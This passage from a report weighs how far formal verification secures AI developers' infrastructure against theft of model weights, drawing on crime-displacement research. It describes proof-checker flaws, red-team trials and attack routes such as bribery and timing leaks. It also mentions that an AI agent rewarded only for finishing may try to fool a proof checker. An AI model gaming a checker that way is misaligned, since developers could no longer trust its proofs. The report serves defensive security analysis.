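An independent checker therefore helps a good deal, because an attacker must find a single proof that fools both programs. But checkers with different authors can still share mistakes. lean4lean, another alternative kernel, had the July flaw because its author had carried over that part of the official design. According to Lean's notes on the July fix (2026), the false proof could also get past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. Lean's developers now advise running an outside checker as well.

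The Lean Kernel Arena is meant to improve such checkers. By November 2026 it was running 36 of them, some of which are variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected every invalid proof, while several others still accepted at least one. The invalid proofs use tricks that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker would catch a new one.

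How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. According to Lean's September 2026 release notes, all three August flaws needed a deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to people who check only their own honest work. The risk is greater for an AI developer that has AI agents write thousands of proofs. If the code has a bug, the theorem is false, and an agent rewarded only for finishing may try to fool the checker. The developer should probably treat such proofs as untrusted even when no outsider is involved.

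### Trials that verified systems passed

The best-known attempt to break into a verified system was part of HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They proved the most critical parts correct and used seL4 to isolate them from other software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work.

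A red team, a group hired to attack the system, easily took over the original quadcopter. After the first rebuild, the team had six weeks and access to the source code and documentation, but found no way in. On the helicopter, the organisers gave the team control of a separate area of the computer that ran the camera software. The team could not break out of that area or disturb the flight controls.

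These trials are stronger evidence than a bug count because the attackers could use any software flaw they found, inside or outside the proofs. They also show that a system can withstand attack even if only part of it is verified, provided that part isolates the rest. But six weeks is short compared with the time a state would spend on a top-priority target, and the trials did not test attacks using bribed staff or tampered chips.

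Firefox has used verified cryptographic code for a common key-exchange calculation since 2017, and Chrome has used cryptographic arithmetic code that comes with a proof since about 2018. No widely reported attack has exploited an error in the proved calculations. That is a good sign, given how many people use these browsers, but attackers usually have easier ways to get at encrypted data than attacking the arithmetic.

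### Did the testers look in the right place?

Testers do not seem to have searched only the unproved code, so the bugs they found there are some evidence about the effect of proofs. Yang and colleagues aimed Csmith at the middle end, where CompCert's proofs were. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs. Claude did not know which parts of lean-zip had theorems.

Another problem is that the pattern is partly true by definition. If a theorem is true of the real machine and the program still misbehaves, the misbehaviour must be something the theorem does not cover. In Verdi, for example, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs because the proof did not cover memory use, although someone running the server would have seen verified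 code crash.

CompCert's middle end and the three systems' protocols suggest that proved code has fewer bugs than similar code without proofs, probably far fewer, though this is not true by definition. Some of the difference may come from the developers, since people who take the trouble to prove things are likely to be careful anyway. Code will get less of that care when AI writes the proofs.

More worryingly, the parts that developers prove may contain few of the bugs to begin with. Fonseca and colleagues counted 555 known bugs in the four unverified systems. Flawless proofs of the protocols would have prevented only the 12 protocol bugs, about 2% of the total. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160, together about 70%. These were mostly reliability problems, so the share among security flaws may be different. Still, *s*, the share of harm that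 proofs remove at the source, could be very small if a developer proves only the most elegant part of each system.

Researchers found all the bugs in this record, and none was discovered through a break-in. Researchers only have to show that a bug exists, while an attacker needs one they can reach on a machine that holds something valuable. Most of these systems were prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed. The absence of known break-ins is also weak evidence of security, because few valuable targets have run mostly verified software and skilled attackers have had little reason to try.

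The places to look for bugs in verified software are fairly clear. Both of lean-zip's bugs were in code that handles an untrusted file before it reaches the proved decompressor. In the distributed systems, the shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools usually came to only a few hundred lines. Defenders can concentrate on that little code, and the test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Attackers can concentrate on it too, and Claude's search of lean-zip took less than a day.

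## How much AI infrastructure software can be verified

The strongest results so far cover ordinary libraries and small kernels, and several of them date from October 2026. An AI developer's data centre runs much larger programs, mostly on processors that these proofs do not model. Its software is therefore not yet verified, and some layers are much further from verification than others.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

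Writing specifications for thousands of libraries would take experts a very long time. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, found a shortcut. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, already has small test programs for many libraries. Each test program passes a string of bytes to some part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program:

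for every input *x* under 64 MB, the program run on *x* exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in the language of the Rocq proof checker. They cover 239 test programs from 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is more than anyone could write by hand. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

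Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These fixes may be the most useful result in the short term, because they help people whose machines the proofs don't cover.

The proofs model a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor, with all its libraries built into one file. Servers mostly use x86 or Arm processors, run many threads at once and load shared libraries when a program starts. A mistake in the C code would usually show up in the RISC-V version too, so the proofs are good evidence that the x86 version is correct, but they don't prove it. Bugs that appear only when several threads interact could also remain.

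The property is also modest, since a library that accepted every forged digital signature would still pass if it never crashed. The proofs don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls. The figure of 123 libraries doesn't give a success rate either, because it leaves out the programs that Claude could not prove, whose specifications Anthropic is also publishing.

In two other cases Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib matches the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. When both interpreters ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, their results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. Tests like this work well for checking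 a specification when a trusted older program already does the same job.

### A kernel with its boot code and devices

The seL4 proofs assume that the boot code, the assembly code and any devices with direct memory access behave correctly, and they cover only a single processor core. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) at MIT removed all of these restrictions for xv6, a small teaching kernel modelled on Unix. They started from the official formal description of RISC-V and added eight cores, shared memory, a disk controller with direct memory access, and power failures at any moment.

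The theorem applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. It implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent after a power failure. The proof also covers a few small programs that run on the kernel. For example, if someone types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

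The project took 102 days, compared with 11 person-years for the first seL4 proof. It produced 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. That is ten times the ratio for seL4, but AI agents wrote most of the proof. The researchers still designed the overall method, were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions that totaled about three times the length of their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V description.

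For a developer worried about stolen weights, the most important gap is confidentiality. The seL4 developers have proved that one program cannot learn another's data on their kernel, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved this for xv6. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, so they ran xv6 to check that it does print something.

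At xv6's ratio of proof to code, verifying just ten million lines of Linux by the same method would take 2.4 billion lines of proof, about 13 times as many as Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. The true figure could be far higher, because proofs tend to grow faster than the statements they prove.

AI may be able to write proofs at this scale, though. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. At that pace, 2.4 billion lines would take one such effort about five and a half years, and several could run in parallel. The human work looks harder to scale up, because someone would have to work out what each part of Linux guarantees to the others while thousands of programmers keep changing it.

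### Moving to x86

Verifying software for ordinary servers means dealing with x86, whose instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started work on x86 verification in mid-September 2026 and had a first result by the end of October. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what appears to be the first proof to cover a 64-bit x86 Linux program from launch to exit.

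Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the library of basic functions that most Linux programs use. Before a simple program's own code begins, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions as the simpler library in Anthropic's RISC-V proofs. It also picks different code for different processors. To compare two pieces of text, glibc uses 316 instructions with 45 jumps on Zellic's test machine, while the simpler library uses 14 instructions with 4 jumps on RISC-V.

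Under the theorem, every run that gets past this start-up phase must end in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during start-up, though the theorem limits what it can do before then. Leip lists several assumptions, including that the processor is exactly the same type as the one in the test machine. A data centre with several generations of processors might need a separate proof for each. Once the first proof exists, AI could probably produce the others with fairly little work. Like Anthropic's proofs, Leip's covers only single-threaded programs that use no shared libraries.

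### A specification for serving a model

None of these projects deals with the software that runs a language model for customers. Keystone, an early-stage project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to build a verified version of that software. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds Keystone through a programme for building production-grade components with AI-written proofs.

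Donaldson (2026), one of the project's leaders, points out that this software has an unusually clean specification. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Given the weights *W* and the tokens so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the next step is a well-defined mathematical function:

next token = *f*(*W*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

A simple program could compute this function directly but would be far too slow. Real serving software processes many customers' requests together, stores intermediate results in scattered blocks of memory and reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. Each shortcut could mix up one customer's data with another's. Keystone aims to prove that the fast program still computes *f*. If the program does, each answer depends only on the weights and that customer's own text, so no other customer's words can leak into it.

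This would prevent a serious kind of failure, but some attacks would remain. The function *f* doesn't specify response time, so if the server answers faster because someone else recently sent the same opening text, a patient attacker may be able to guess that text. *f* also doesn't specify who can read the file that holds *W*. The project would need separate theorems for file access and for denial-of-service attacks, which Donaldson also names as a danger.

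### Coverage from the server to the office

The table shows the closest existing proofs for each layer of an AI developer's software in late 2026.

| Layer | State | Closest existing proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | In progress | No-crash proofs for libraries on RISC-V; Keystone has begun work on the server itself |
| GPU driver | Apparently untouched | xv6's small disk driver |
| Compiler | Largely solved for C, open for GPU code | CompCert; proofs about compiled programs, which avoid trusting the compiler |
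| Operating system and hypervisor | Proved for small systems | seL4 and xv6; seL4 as a hypervisor only on 32-bit Arm |
| Firmware | Mostly untouched | xv6's own boot code |
| Cluster management | Fragments | Research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent; Amazon's authorisation engine |
| Office IT | Almost untouched | Cryptographic code in browsers |

GPU drivers are a special case because GPUs use direct memory access. The xv6 result shows that engineers can verify a driver for a disk controller, which also uses direct memory access, but a GPU is far more complex. Verifying a GPU driver would also require a formal model of the GPU, which the manufacturer may not want to publish. GPUVerify, an earlier tool by Donaldson and colleagues, checks programs running on the GPU, but not the driver, for data races, in which threads access the same memory without coordination and at least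 one of them changes it.

The lack of a precise model of the GPU's own instructions is also a problem for compilers. Without one, researchers can't prove properties of compiled GPU code directly, as they can with code compiled for ordinary processors. For now, developers mostly have to rely on testing.

The xv6 theorem assumes that the kernel's exact bytes are in memory each time the machine starts, and firmware normally puts them there. Network cards, GPUs and the controllers that manage servers remotely also have firmware, much of it closed-source. Because the new methods work on compiled code, a hardware owner could in principle apply them to firmware without seeing the source, but would still need to know what the firmware is supposed to do.

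Cluster management software controls which programs run on which machines and who can issue commands. Amazon Web Services uses a verified program to decide whether a request has permission, which is probably one of the most valuable uses of a proof, but people still write the rules that the program applies. Many clusters store their state in etcd, the database that Claude failed to model faithfully.

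Office IT includes email, laptops, chat programs and other tools the staff use. Most of it comes from outside companies and changes often. A developer can do little to verify it, yet an intruder there may find passwords that give access to the data centre.

AI is already useful for finding bugs in all kinds of code, which can make verification coverage look better than it is. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's coding tool asked Claude to write a formal model of a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but note that finding them doesn't show the code is correct. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes another project, in which AI agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three real programs with almost no human work and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems is a poor measure of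 how much of each program they cover.

Partial coverage lowers *s*, the share of harm that proofs remove at the source. If 70% of the harm comes through software flaws, and proofs close a tenth of the flaws attackers would otherwise use, then *s* is only 0.07, and the residual risk can't fall below 0.93 without diffusion of benefits. These numbers are invented, but similar ones seem realistic for a developer that installed all the verified software now available. An attacker who finds the compression library secure would look for a flaw in the GPU driver. Bribery and burglary become relatively more attractive only when the remaining software flaws are hard to find.

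### Proofs for software that keeps changing

Even a complete set of proofs would soon be out of date. When the seL4 developers added one feature to their kernel, verifying it again took about a person-year. Amazon's engineers have used tools that search for proofs automatically, and Donaldson reports that code that had passed could fail after a small and seemingly unrelated edit. On the authorisation engine, this problem grew with the program and eventually delayed releases.

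Donaldson expects AI to help a lot here, since language models are good at repairing broken proofs. That would remove one of the oldest objections to formal verification, that real programs change too fast for it. It might also shorten the wait for a new proof after an urgent fix. Until the proof is ready, the developer must either run the new code unproved or keep the flaw. If an AI system can repair the proof in an hour, the wait hardly matters.

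AI may help less with methods that explore every state a program can reach, because it can't reduce the number of states. Donaldson also predicts that easy access to AI will leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know just enough to get results. This could make specifications harder to review.

Security specialists rank several other measures above formal verification. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 people from industry, government and research, then held a workshop to rank possible measures. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, and confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-protected area, came fourth. Formal verification was also not among the six most cost-effective measures.

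The ranking is weak evidence about proofs of infrastructure software. The sample was small, and the category mainly covered preventing particular dangerous actions by AI systems, such as copying data out without permission. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several team members work for companies that could gain from the recommendations, including one whose products relate to formal verification. If anything, this would have pushed proofs up the list. The low cost-effectiveness rating may soon be out of date because the price of a proof is falling quickly.

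### A data centre built to be provable

An owner could build a data centre with much less to verify than an ordinary one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes this for facilities that run trained models and need to reach Security Level 5.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions. Some of the links between them are data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no data can travel back, whatever the software does. An intruder who took over a computer on the sensor's side could receive data through the diode but couldn't send any back through it.

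One-way links alone are not enough, because a model needs to receive questions and return answers. RAND proposes formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions. Designers would give each component only the features it needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits, and use formal methods for the most important parts. This avoids much of the scaling problem with Linux, because a component with one job can be small enough that people can understand its whole specification. It also fits RAND's earlier advice not to rely on software alone at the most critical points.

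The facility has limited outside connections, its software is fixed, and few people may enter. An AI agent that browses the web or works in a customer's own systems would be hard to run there. Engineers could not install a faster version of the serving software every week, and repairs would take longer. RAND therefore recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

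RAND considers the technology ready and wants work to begin on detailed designs and prototypes. But the proposal covers only models that have finished training. The weights are first produced on a training cluster, where researchers constantly change the code and need access to the results. A thief who gets into the cluster can copy the model before it reaches the secure facility.

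## What evaluations of crime prevention found about displacement

A developer that proves its software correct needs to know how many blocked attackers will try another way in. Nobody has measured this for verified software, but criminologists have measured it for burglary, robbery, drug dealing and many other crimes. They usually find that most blocked crime doesn't move. The evidence is good for movement between places but much thinner for changes of method. The finding probably doesn't hold for a state determined to get one developer's model weights.

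### How a crime can move

In 1976 Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms of displacement, which Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, illustrates with everyday crimes. Two of them are tactical displacement, such as bribing an engineer instead of exploiting a bug, and target displacement, such as turning to a competitor. For a group that wants an AI developer's weights, the other three might look like this:

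- Territorial displacement: the group attacks the developer's data centre in another country.
- Temporal displacement: the group waits for a better moment, such as when an urgent fix is running without a proof.
- Functional displacement: the group gives up on the weights and commits another kind of crime, such as extortion.

Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added perpetrator displacement, in which one offender stops and another takes over. They also distinguished benign displacement, where the new crime does less harm than the old one, from malign displacement, where it does more. In the formula for residual risk, *r*, the relative harm of a redirected attack, is below 1 for benign displacement and above 1 for malign displacement.

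These forms can combine. Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994) describes a burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood, changes tactics and works at a different time of day. With so many possible combinations, researchers may never be able to measure displacement fully.

### Why a blocked offender may give up

Andresen takes from the criminologist Steven Lab four conditions that must all hold for displacement to be complete. Offenders must have a fixed need for crime, as a diabetic has a fixed need for insulin whatever its price. They must be willing to change their place, time, method or target. They must act rationally, because someone who ignores risks would carry on as before. Suitable alternatives must also exist.

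Andresen points out that the condition about rationality undermines the case for complete displacement. If offenders move because a crime has become too risky or too unrewarding, the alternatives may be too risky or unrewarding as well, and then some offenders will stop. This is the rational-choice account of crime. In its simplest form, an alternative is worth trying only if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the prize is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of trying, including the effort and the risk of punishment. Suppose a blocked attacker could try to bribe an employee, with a 5% chance of success and a cost of 20. An attacker who values the weights at 100 can expect to gain only 5, so bribery isn't worth it. For an attacker who values them at 1,000, the expected gain is 50, so bribery is worth trying. The same proof makes one attacker give up and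 the other change methods.

The chance of success and the cost also depend on the attacker's abilities. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of an offence that affect an offender's decision, such as the skills it takes, the danger and the likely reward. Offences differ so much in these properties that many apparent alternatives are not open to a given offender. Someone skilled at exploiting software from abroad may not know how to recruit one of the target's employees.

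Offenders also prefer targets and methods they already know, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for American police. Highly motivated offenders may learn new skills, but this takes time, so crime falls for a while even if they eventually return.

Interviews with burglars fit this account. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did after something prevented a burglary, 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

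Even people with a very strong motive don't always switch methods. After England and Wales removed carbon monoxide from household gas, suicides fell, and researchers found no shift to other methods. The effect was smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. Hesseling also cites a 1993 review that found some switching when lethal methods became harder to access.

### Measuring displacement with three areas

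Researchers measure displacement by counting crimes before and after a preventive intervention in at least three areas. The treated area receives the intervention. The buffer area, often a ring around the treated area, is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area resembles the treated area but is not affected by the intervention, so it shows what would probably have happened without it.

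Suppose a town fits better locks in one neighbourhood and counts burglaries in the year before and the year after. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Area | Before | After | Expected without the locks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 100 | 180 | 80 fewer |
| Buffer | 100 | 110 | 90 | 20 more |
| Control | 400 | 360 | 360 | None |

Burglaries fell by 10% in the control area, so the researchers expect the same fall in the other two areas without the locks. The locks prevented 80 burglaries in the treated area, but the buffer area had 20 more than expected. The town therefore had 60 fewer burglaries than expected, and a quarter of the prevented burglaries seem to have moved to the buffer area.

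A common measure, the weighted displacement quotient, gives the same answer. It divides the change in the buffer area by the change in the treated area, after expressing both as a proportion of the crimes in the control area:

(110/360 − 100/400) ÷ (100/360 − 200/400) = −0.25

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a positive result points to diffusion of benefits, a result between 0 and −1 points to displacement smaller than the gain, and a result below −1 means that displacement exceeded the gain. If the displaced burglaries all stayed in the buffer area and did as much harm as the original ones, *d* (the fraction of blocked attacks that offenders try again) would be 0.25 and *r* would be 1.

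The buffer can be a method as well as a place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* suggests that after a town gates its alleys to stop burglars entering from the back, researchers should check whether more of them enter from the front. To do so, researchers have to think of that alternative beforehand and have records that distinguish front entries from rear ones.

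The method also needs a lot of crimes. Andresen imagines a three-by-three grid of neighbourhoods, with ten crimes a month in the middle one and five in each of the others. A preventive measure halves crime in the middle, and the five blocked crimes each move to a different surrounding neighbourhood. Those five neighbourhoods now have six crimes a month instead of five, an increase too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, so a study would probably report no displacement even though every blocked crime moved. Thefts of model weights are far rarer than burglaries and may go unnoticed, so an AI developer could not measure displacement this way from its own incidents.

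### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the most useful review for AI security. It covers situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the people who commit them. Formal verification is similar because it makes software harder to hack without trying to change the hackers.

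Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations, and 102 of them allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. Many evaluations allowed several checks, so there were 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The breakdown by type covers 572 observations:

| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
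| Territorial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Functional | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement was more common than diffusion in every type except territorial. Territorial observations make up nearly half the total, which is why the totals, often cited by criminologists, show diffusion to be about as common as displacement. Without the territorial observations, displacement appeared in 28% of the remaining observations and diffusion in 17%. For an AI developer worried about bribery, or about thieves turning to a competitor, the tactical and target rows are more relevant than the total.

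The 26% figure measures how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not what share of the blocked crimes moved elsewhere, so using it as a value for *d* would be a mistake. If displacement occurred in a quarter of cases, the figure would be about the same whether all the blocked crimes moved in those cases or only a tenth did.

Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the displacement with that of the gain. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the treated area, so the measures still produced a net reduction on average. This is closer to an estimate of *d* × *r*, and it suggests a value below 1. However, these 13 studies measured only movement between places.

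Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. John Eck looked at 33 studies in 1993, and only three reported a substantial amount of displacement. Of the 55 studies in Hesseling's review, 40% found none. Andresen draws a less comforting conclusion from this older work: researchers found some displacement more often than not, though it was rarely complete. Both readings are fair because they depend on whether one counts studies or observations. A study that checks for displacement five times and finds it once counts as a study with displacement, but only one of its five observations is positive.

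Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, combined the results of 16 studies of policing concentrated on small areas. Each study had counts for treated areas, the buffer areas next to them, and control areas. Some studies allowed several calculations, so the team used the most favourable ones for a best case and the least favourable ones for a worst case. In the best case, crime fell by about 28% in the treated areas and 12% in the buffer areas, compared with the control areas. In the worst case, the falls were about 13% and 4%, and the 4% could have been due to chance. Neither case shows crime moving into the buffer areas on average.

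Studies of small areas might miss displacement if offenders move further away. In 2014, Telep and colleagues therefore reviewed measures covering medium-sized and large areas. They combined 20 studies and found that crime fell significantly, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Evaluators of New Deal for Communities, a British programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods, found territorial displacement in 2% of 383 buffer zones, diffusion in 23% and neither in the rest.

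Recent reviews have reached similar conclusions. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote a 2018 report, which Weisburd co-edited, as finding that extra policing of crime hot spots reduces crime without simply displacing it and tends to help nearby areas too. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) also concludes that displacement is not common.

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure diffusion found signs of it. That share is much higher than the 27% that Guerette and Bowers found, but the two figures are compatible. CREST counted studies instead of individual checks, and researchers who set out to measure diffusion probably had some reason to expect it.

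These reviews are not fully independent, because they share many studies and several authors. Most of them concern places. There are enough systematic reviews of place-based strategies that *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) could review those alone. Nothing comparable exists for offenders switching methods.

### Changes of method are easy to miss

Only 49 of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned tactical displacement, and few of those evaluations could measure it reliably. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns against treating any of the rates as exact probabilities. The reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the original studies had designs too weak to show whether it had occurred.

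One of the better studies, by Bowers, Johnson and Alex Hirschfield, did find a change of method. It tracked burglaries over time in an English area where gates had closed off the alleys behind houses. More burglars began to come in through the front or by other routes, but not immediately, so a study that stopped early would have missed the change. Burglary still fell substantially overall, which means the burglaries by other routes replaced only part of those the gates had prevented.

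Whether a study finds displacement can depend heavily on which kind researchers look for, as an experiment in Jersey City shows. In 2006, David Weisburd and colleagues published a study of police crackdowns on drug dealing and prostitution, which they chose because people commit these crimes for money and might be expected to move. The crimes did not move to nearby streets, and those streets became safer. But Andresen notes that the researchers did find tactical displacement, meaning that offenders changed their methods. Someone who knew only the result about places would have wrongly concluded that offenders had stopped adapting.

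A researcher who watched drug dealers on two streets in Amsterdam saw them adapt by warning each other about police with radios, using disguises and foreign languages, and changing their hours and locations. Police records of drug offences would have shown little of this.

EUCPN adds that some tactical changes are too small to detect easily. Offenders can also move to crimes that few people report, or to places whose police records the researchers can't get. Most evaluations follow crime for less than two years, which may be too short for offenders who have to learn a new method. These problems mostly make displacement look rarer than it is, so 22% is probably too low for tactical displacement. Crime in a buffer area can also rise for unrelated reasons, which makes displacement look more common than it is, but a good control area reduces this error.

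### Would a state behave like a burglar?

The four conditions for complete displacement usually don't hold for burglars, but they hold fairly well for a state that has made obtaining one developer's weights a top priority.

An intelligence agency ordered to get particular weights has a more fixed need to offend than a burglar who wants money, because the burglar can skip any particular burglary and the agency can't meet its orders by stealing something else. The agency's need is still not completely fixed. Its government might decide to spend the money on training its own model instead, and the weights lose much of their value once better models appear. If proofs delay a theft by a year, the stolen weights may be worth far less.

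An agency can also switch methods more easily than a burglar, because it employs some people who write exploits, others who recruit informants and others who know how to get into buildings. Cornish and Clarke's point about skills applies less here, since a method that one employee can't use may be routine for another department. The agency may still need time to move an operation between teams.

Agencies plan their operations and compare the options, so the rational-choice inequality *p* × *V* > *C* should describe them at least as well as it describes burglars. But *V* can be so large that a method with a very small chance of success may be worth trying repeatedly, even after it fails. *C* does rise when an agency has to switch from remote hacking to bribery or burglary, because its people may then face arrest.

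Alternatives certainly exist, since many of the ways of stealing weights that RAND lists don't require a software flaw.

For a top-priority operation, *d* is probably close to 1, so any reduction in risk has to come mostly from a lower *r*, that is, from the remaining methods being slower, less reliable or easier to notice. The crime studies give some reason for hope. After London post offices installed security screens, robbers switched to threatening staff with guns through the screen, which worked less well. Hesseling reports that successful robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, while failed attempts rose because of the switch.

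Most state operations are not top priority. An agency running many routine operations has limited staff and a long list of targets, so it may well drop a developer that has become hard to attack. The evidence from ordinary crime is therefore more useful for routine operations than for top-priority ones, even though both are the work of professionals.

The findings about territory are harder to apply to hackers. Burglars prefer places near home or along routes they know, which is one reason crime often doesn't move far. An attacker on the internet can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the same city. Familiarity with methods probably matters more to hackers. A group used to exploiting bugs will most likely look for another bug in unverified software, or try stolen passwords, before it tries to bribe anyone. AI systems could weaken this tendency by helping attackers learn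 unfamiliar methods faster.

The findings on diffusion are also hard to apply to AI security. Criminologists explain diffusion partly by the uncertainty of offenders, who don't know how far a new measure reaches and so avoid more places than they need to. A patient agency can find out which components have proofs, especially if the developer publishes them. Verification can still reduce other attacks directly, as when verified access control also stops an insider, but the crime studies did not measure that kind of diffusion. The 27% figure is therefore almost no evidence about *b*, the fraction by which verification reduces other attacks.

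### Criminals who steal for profit

Criminals who want money are much more like the people in the studies than states are. They have limited time and skills, and they stop when a crime is no longer profitable. A gang that planned to steal a developer's customer records and demand a ransom would probably not start recruiting the developer's employees just because the bug it usually exploits was gone. For such a gang, *d* could be well below 1.

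Even so, the averages probably understate how often professional criminals adapt, because the evaluations also cover casual offenders, such as shoplifters and vandals, who are the most likely to give up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists career criminals and people driven by money among those more likely to displace, particularly to targets that pay about as well. The dealers in Amsterdam are a good example. A criminal group with several specialists may resemble a small intelligence agency more than a lone burglar.

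Profit-driven attackers seem especially likely to switch targets, a change found in a third of the observations that checked for it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types* describes one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains. British thieves switched from new cars with steering locks to older cars without them.

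When thieves go elsewhere, the developer they avoid benefits more than the public does. If three developers have similar models and only one verifies its software, a thief can steal a model about as dangerous from either of the others. For the public, *r* is then close to 1, even though the verified developer has lost nothing. Verifying open-source libraries that all three developers use would leave the thief fewer easy alternatives than verifying one company's private code.

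## Where attacks went after cards, cars, airports and software were hardened

Most of the crime-prevention studies looked at measures that made a crime somewhat harder, such as better locks or extra patrols, whereas a proof is supposed to block one kind of attack almost completely. A few older measures came close. Chips made bank cards very hard to copy, immobilisers stopped thieves from hot-wiring cars, metal detectors kept guns off aircraft, and safer programming languages kept a class of bugs out of new Android code. The blocked attack declined sharply each time, but displacement varied a lot. Perhaps a third of the prevented car thefts moved to other cars, while other terrorist attacks may have replaced nearly all the prevented hijackings.

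### Chip cards and the stripe on the back

British bank cards used to keep their data on a magnetic stripe. A criminal who hid a reader on a cash machine could copy the stripe onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy because it computes a new code for each payment using a secret key that never leaves the chip. British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs between 2003 and 2006.

The table shows losses on UK-issued cards in millions of pounds. The figures for 2004 and 2008 are from APACS, then the payments association, and the later ones are from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. In remote purchase fraud, a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post.

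| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Remote purchase | 150.8 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | 504.8 | 609.9 | 618.1 | 594.9 |

Counterfeiting rose at first because banks had left the magnetic stripe on the new chip cards so that customers could pay in countries without chip readers. Criminals kept copying stripes in Britain and used the fake cards abroad, where losses on UK cards rose from £92.5 million in 2004 to £230.1 million in 2008. Counterfeiting collapsed only as other countries adopted chips too. Software has the same problem when a verified server still accepts an old, insecure protocol to support customers with older software.

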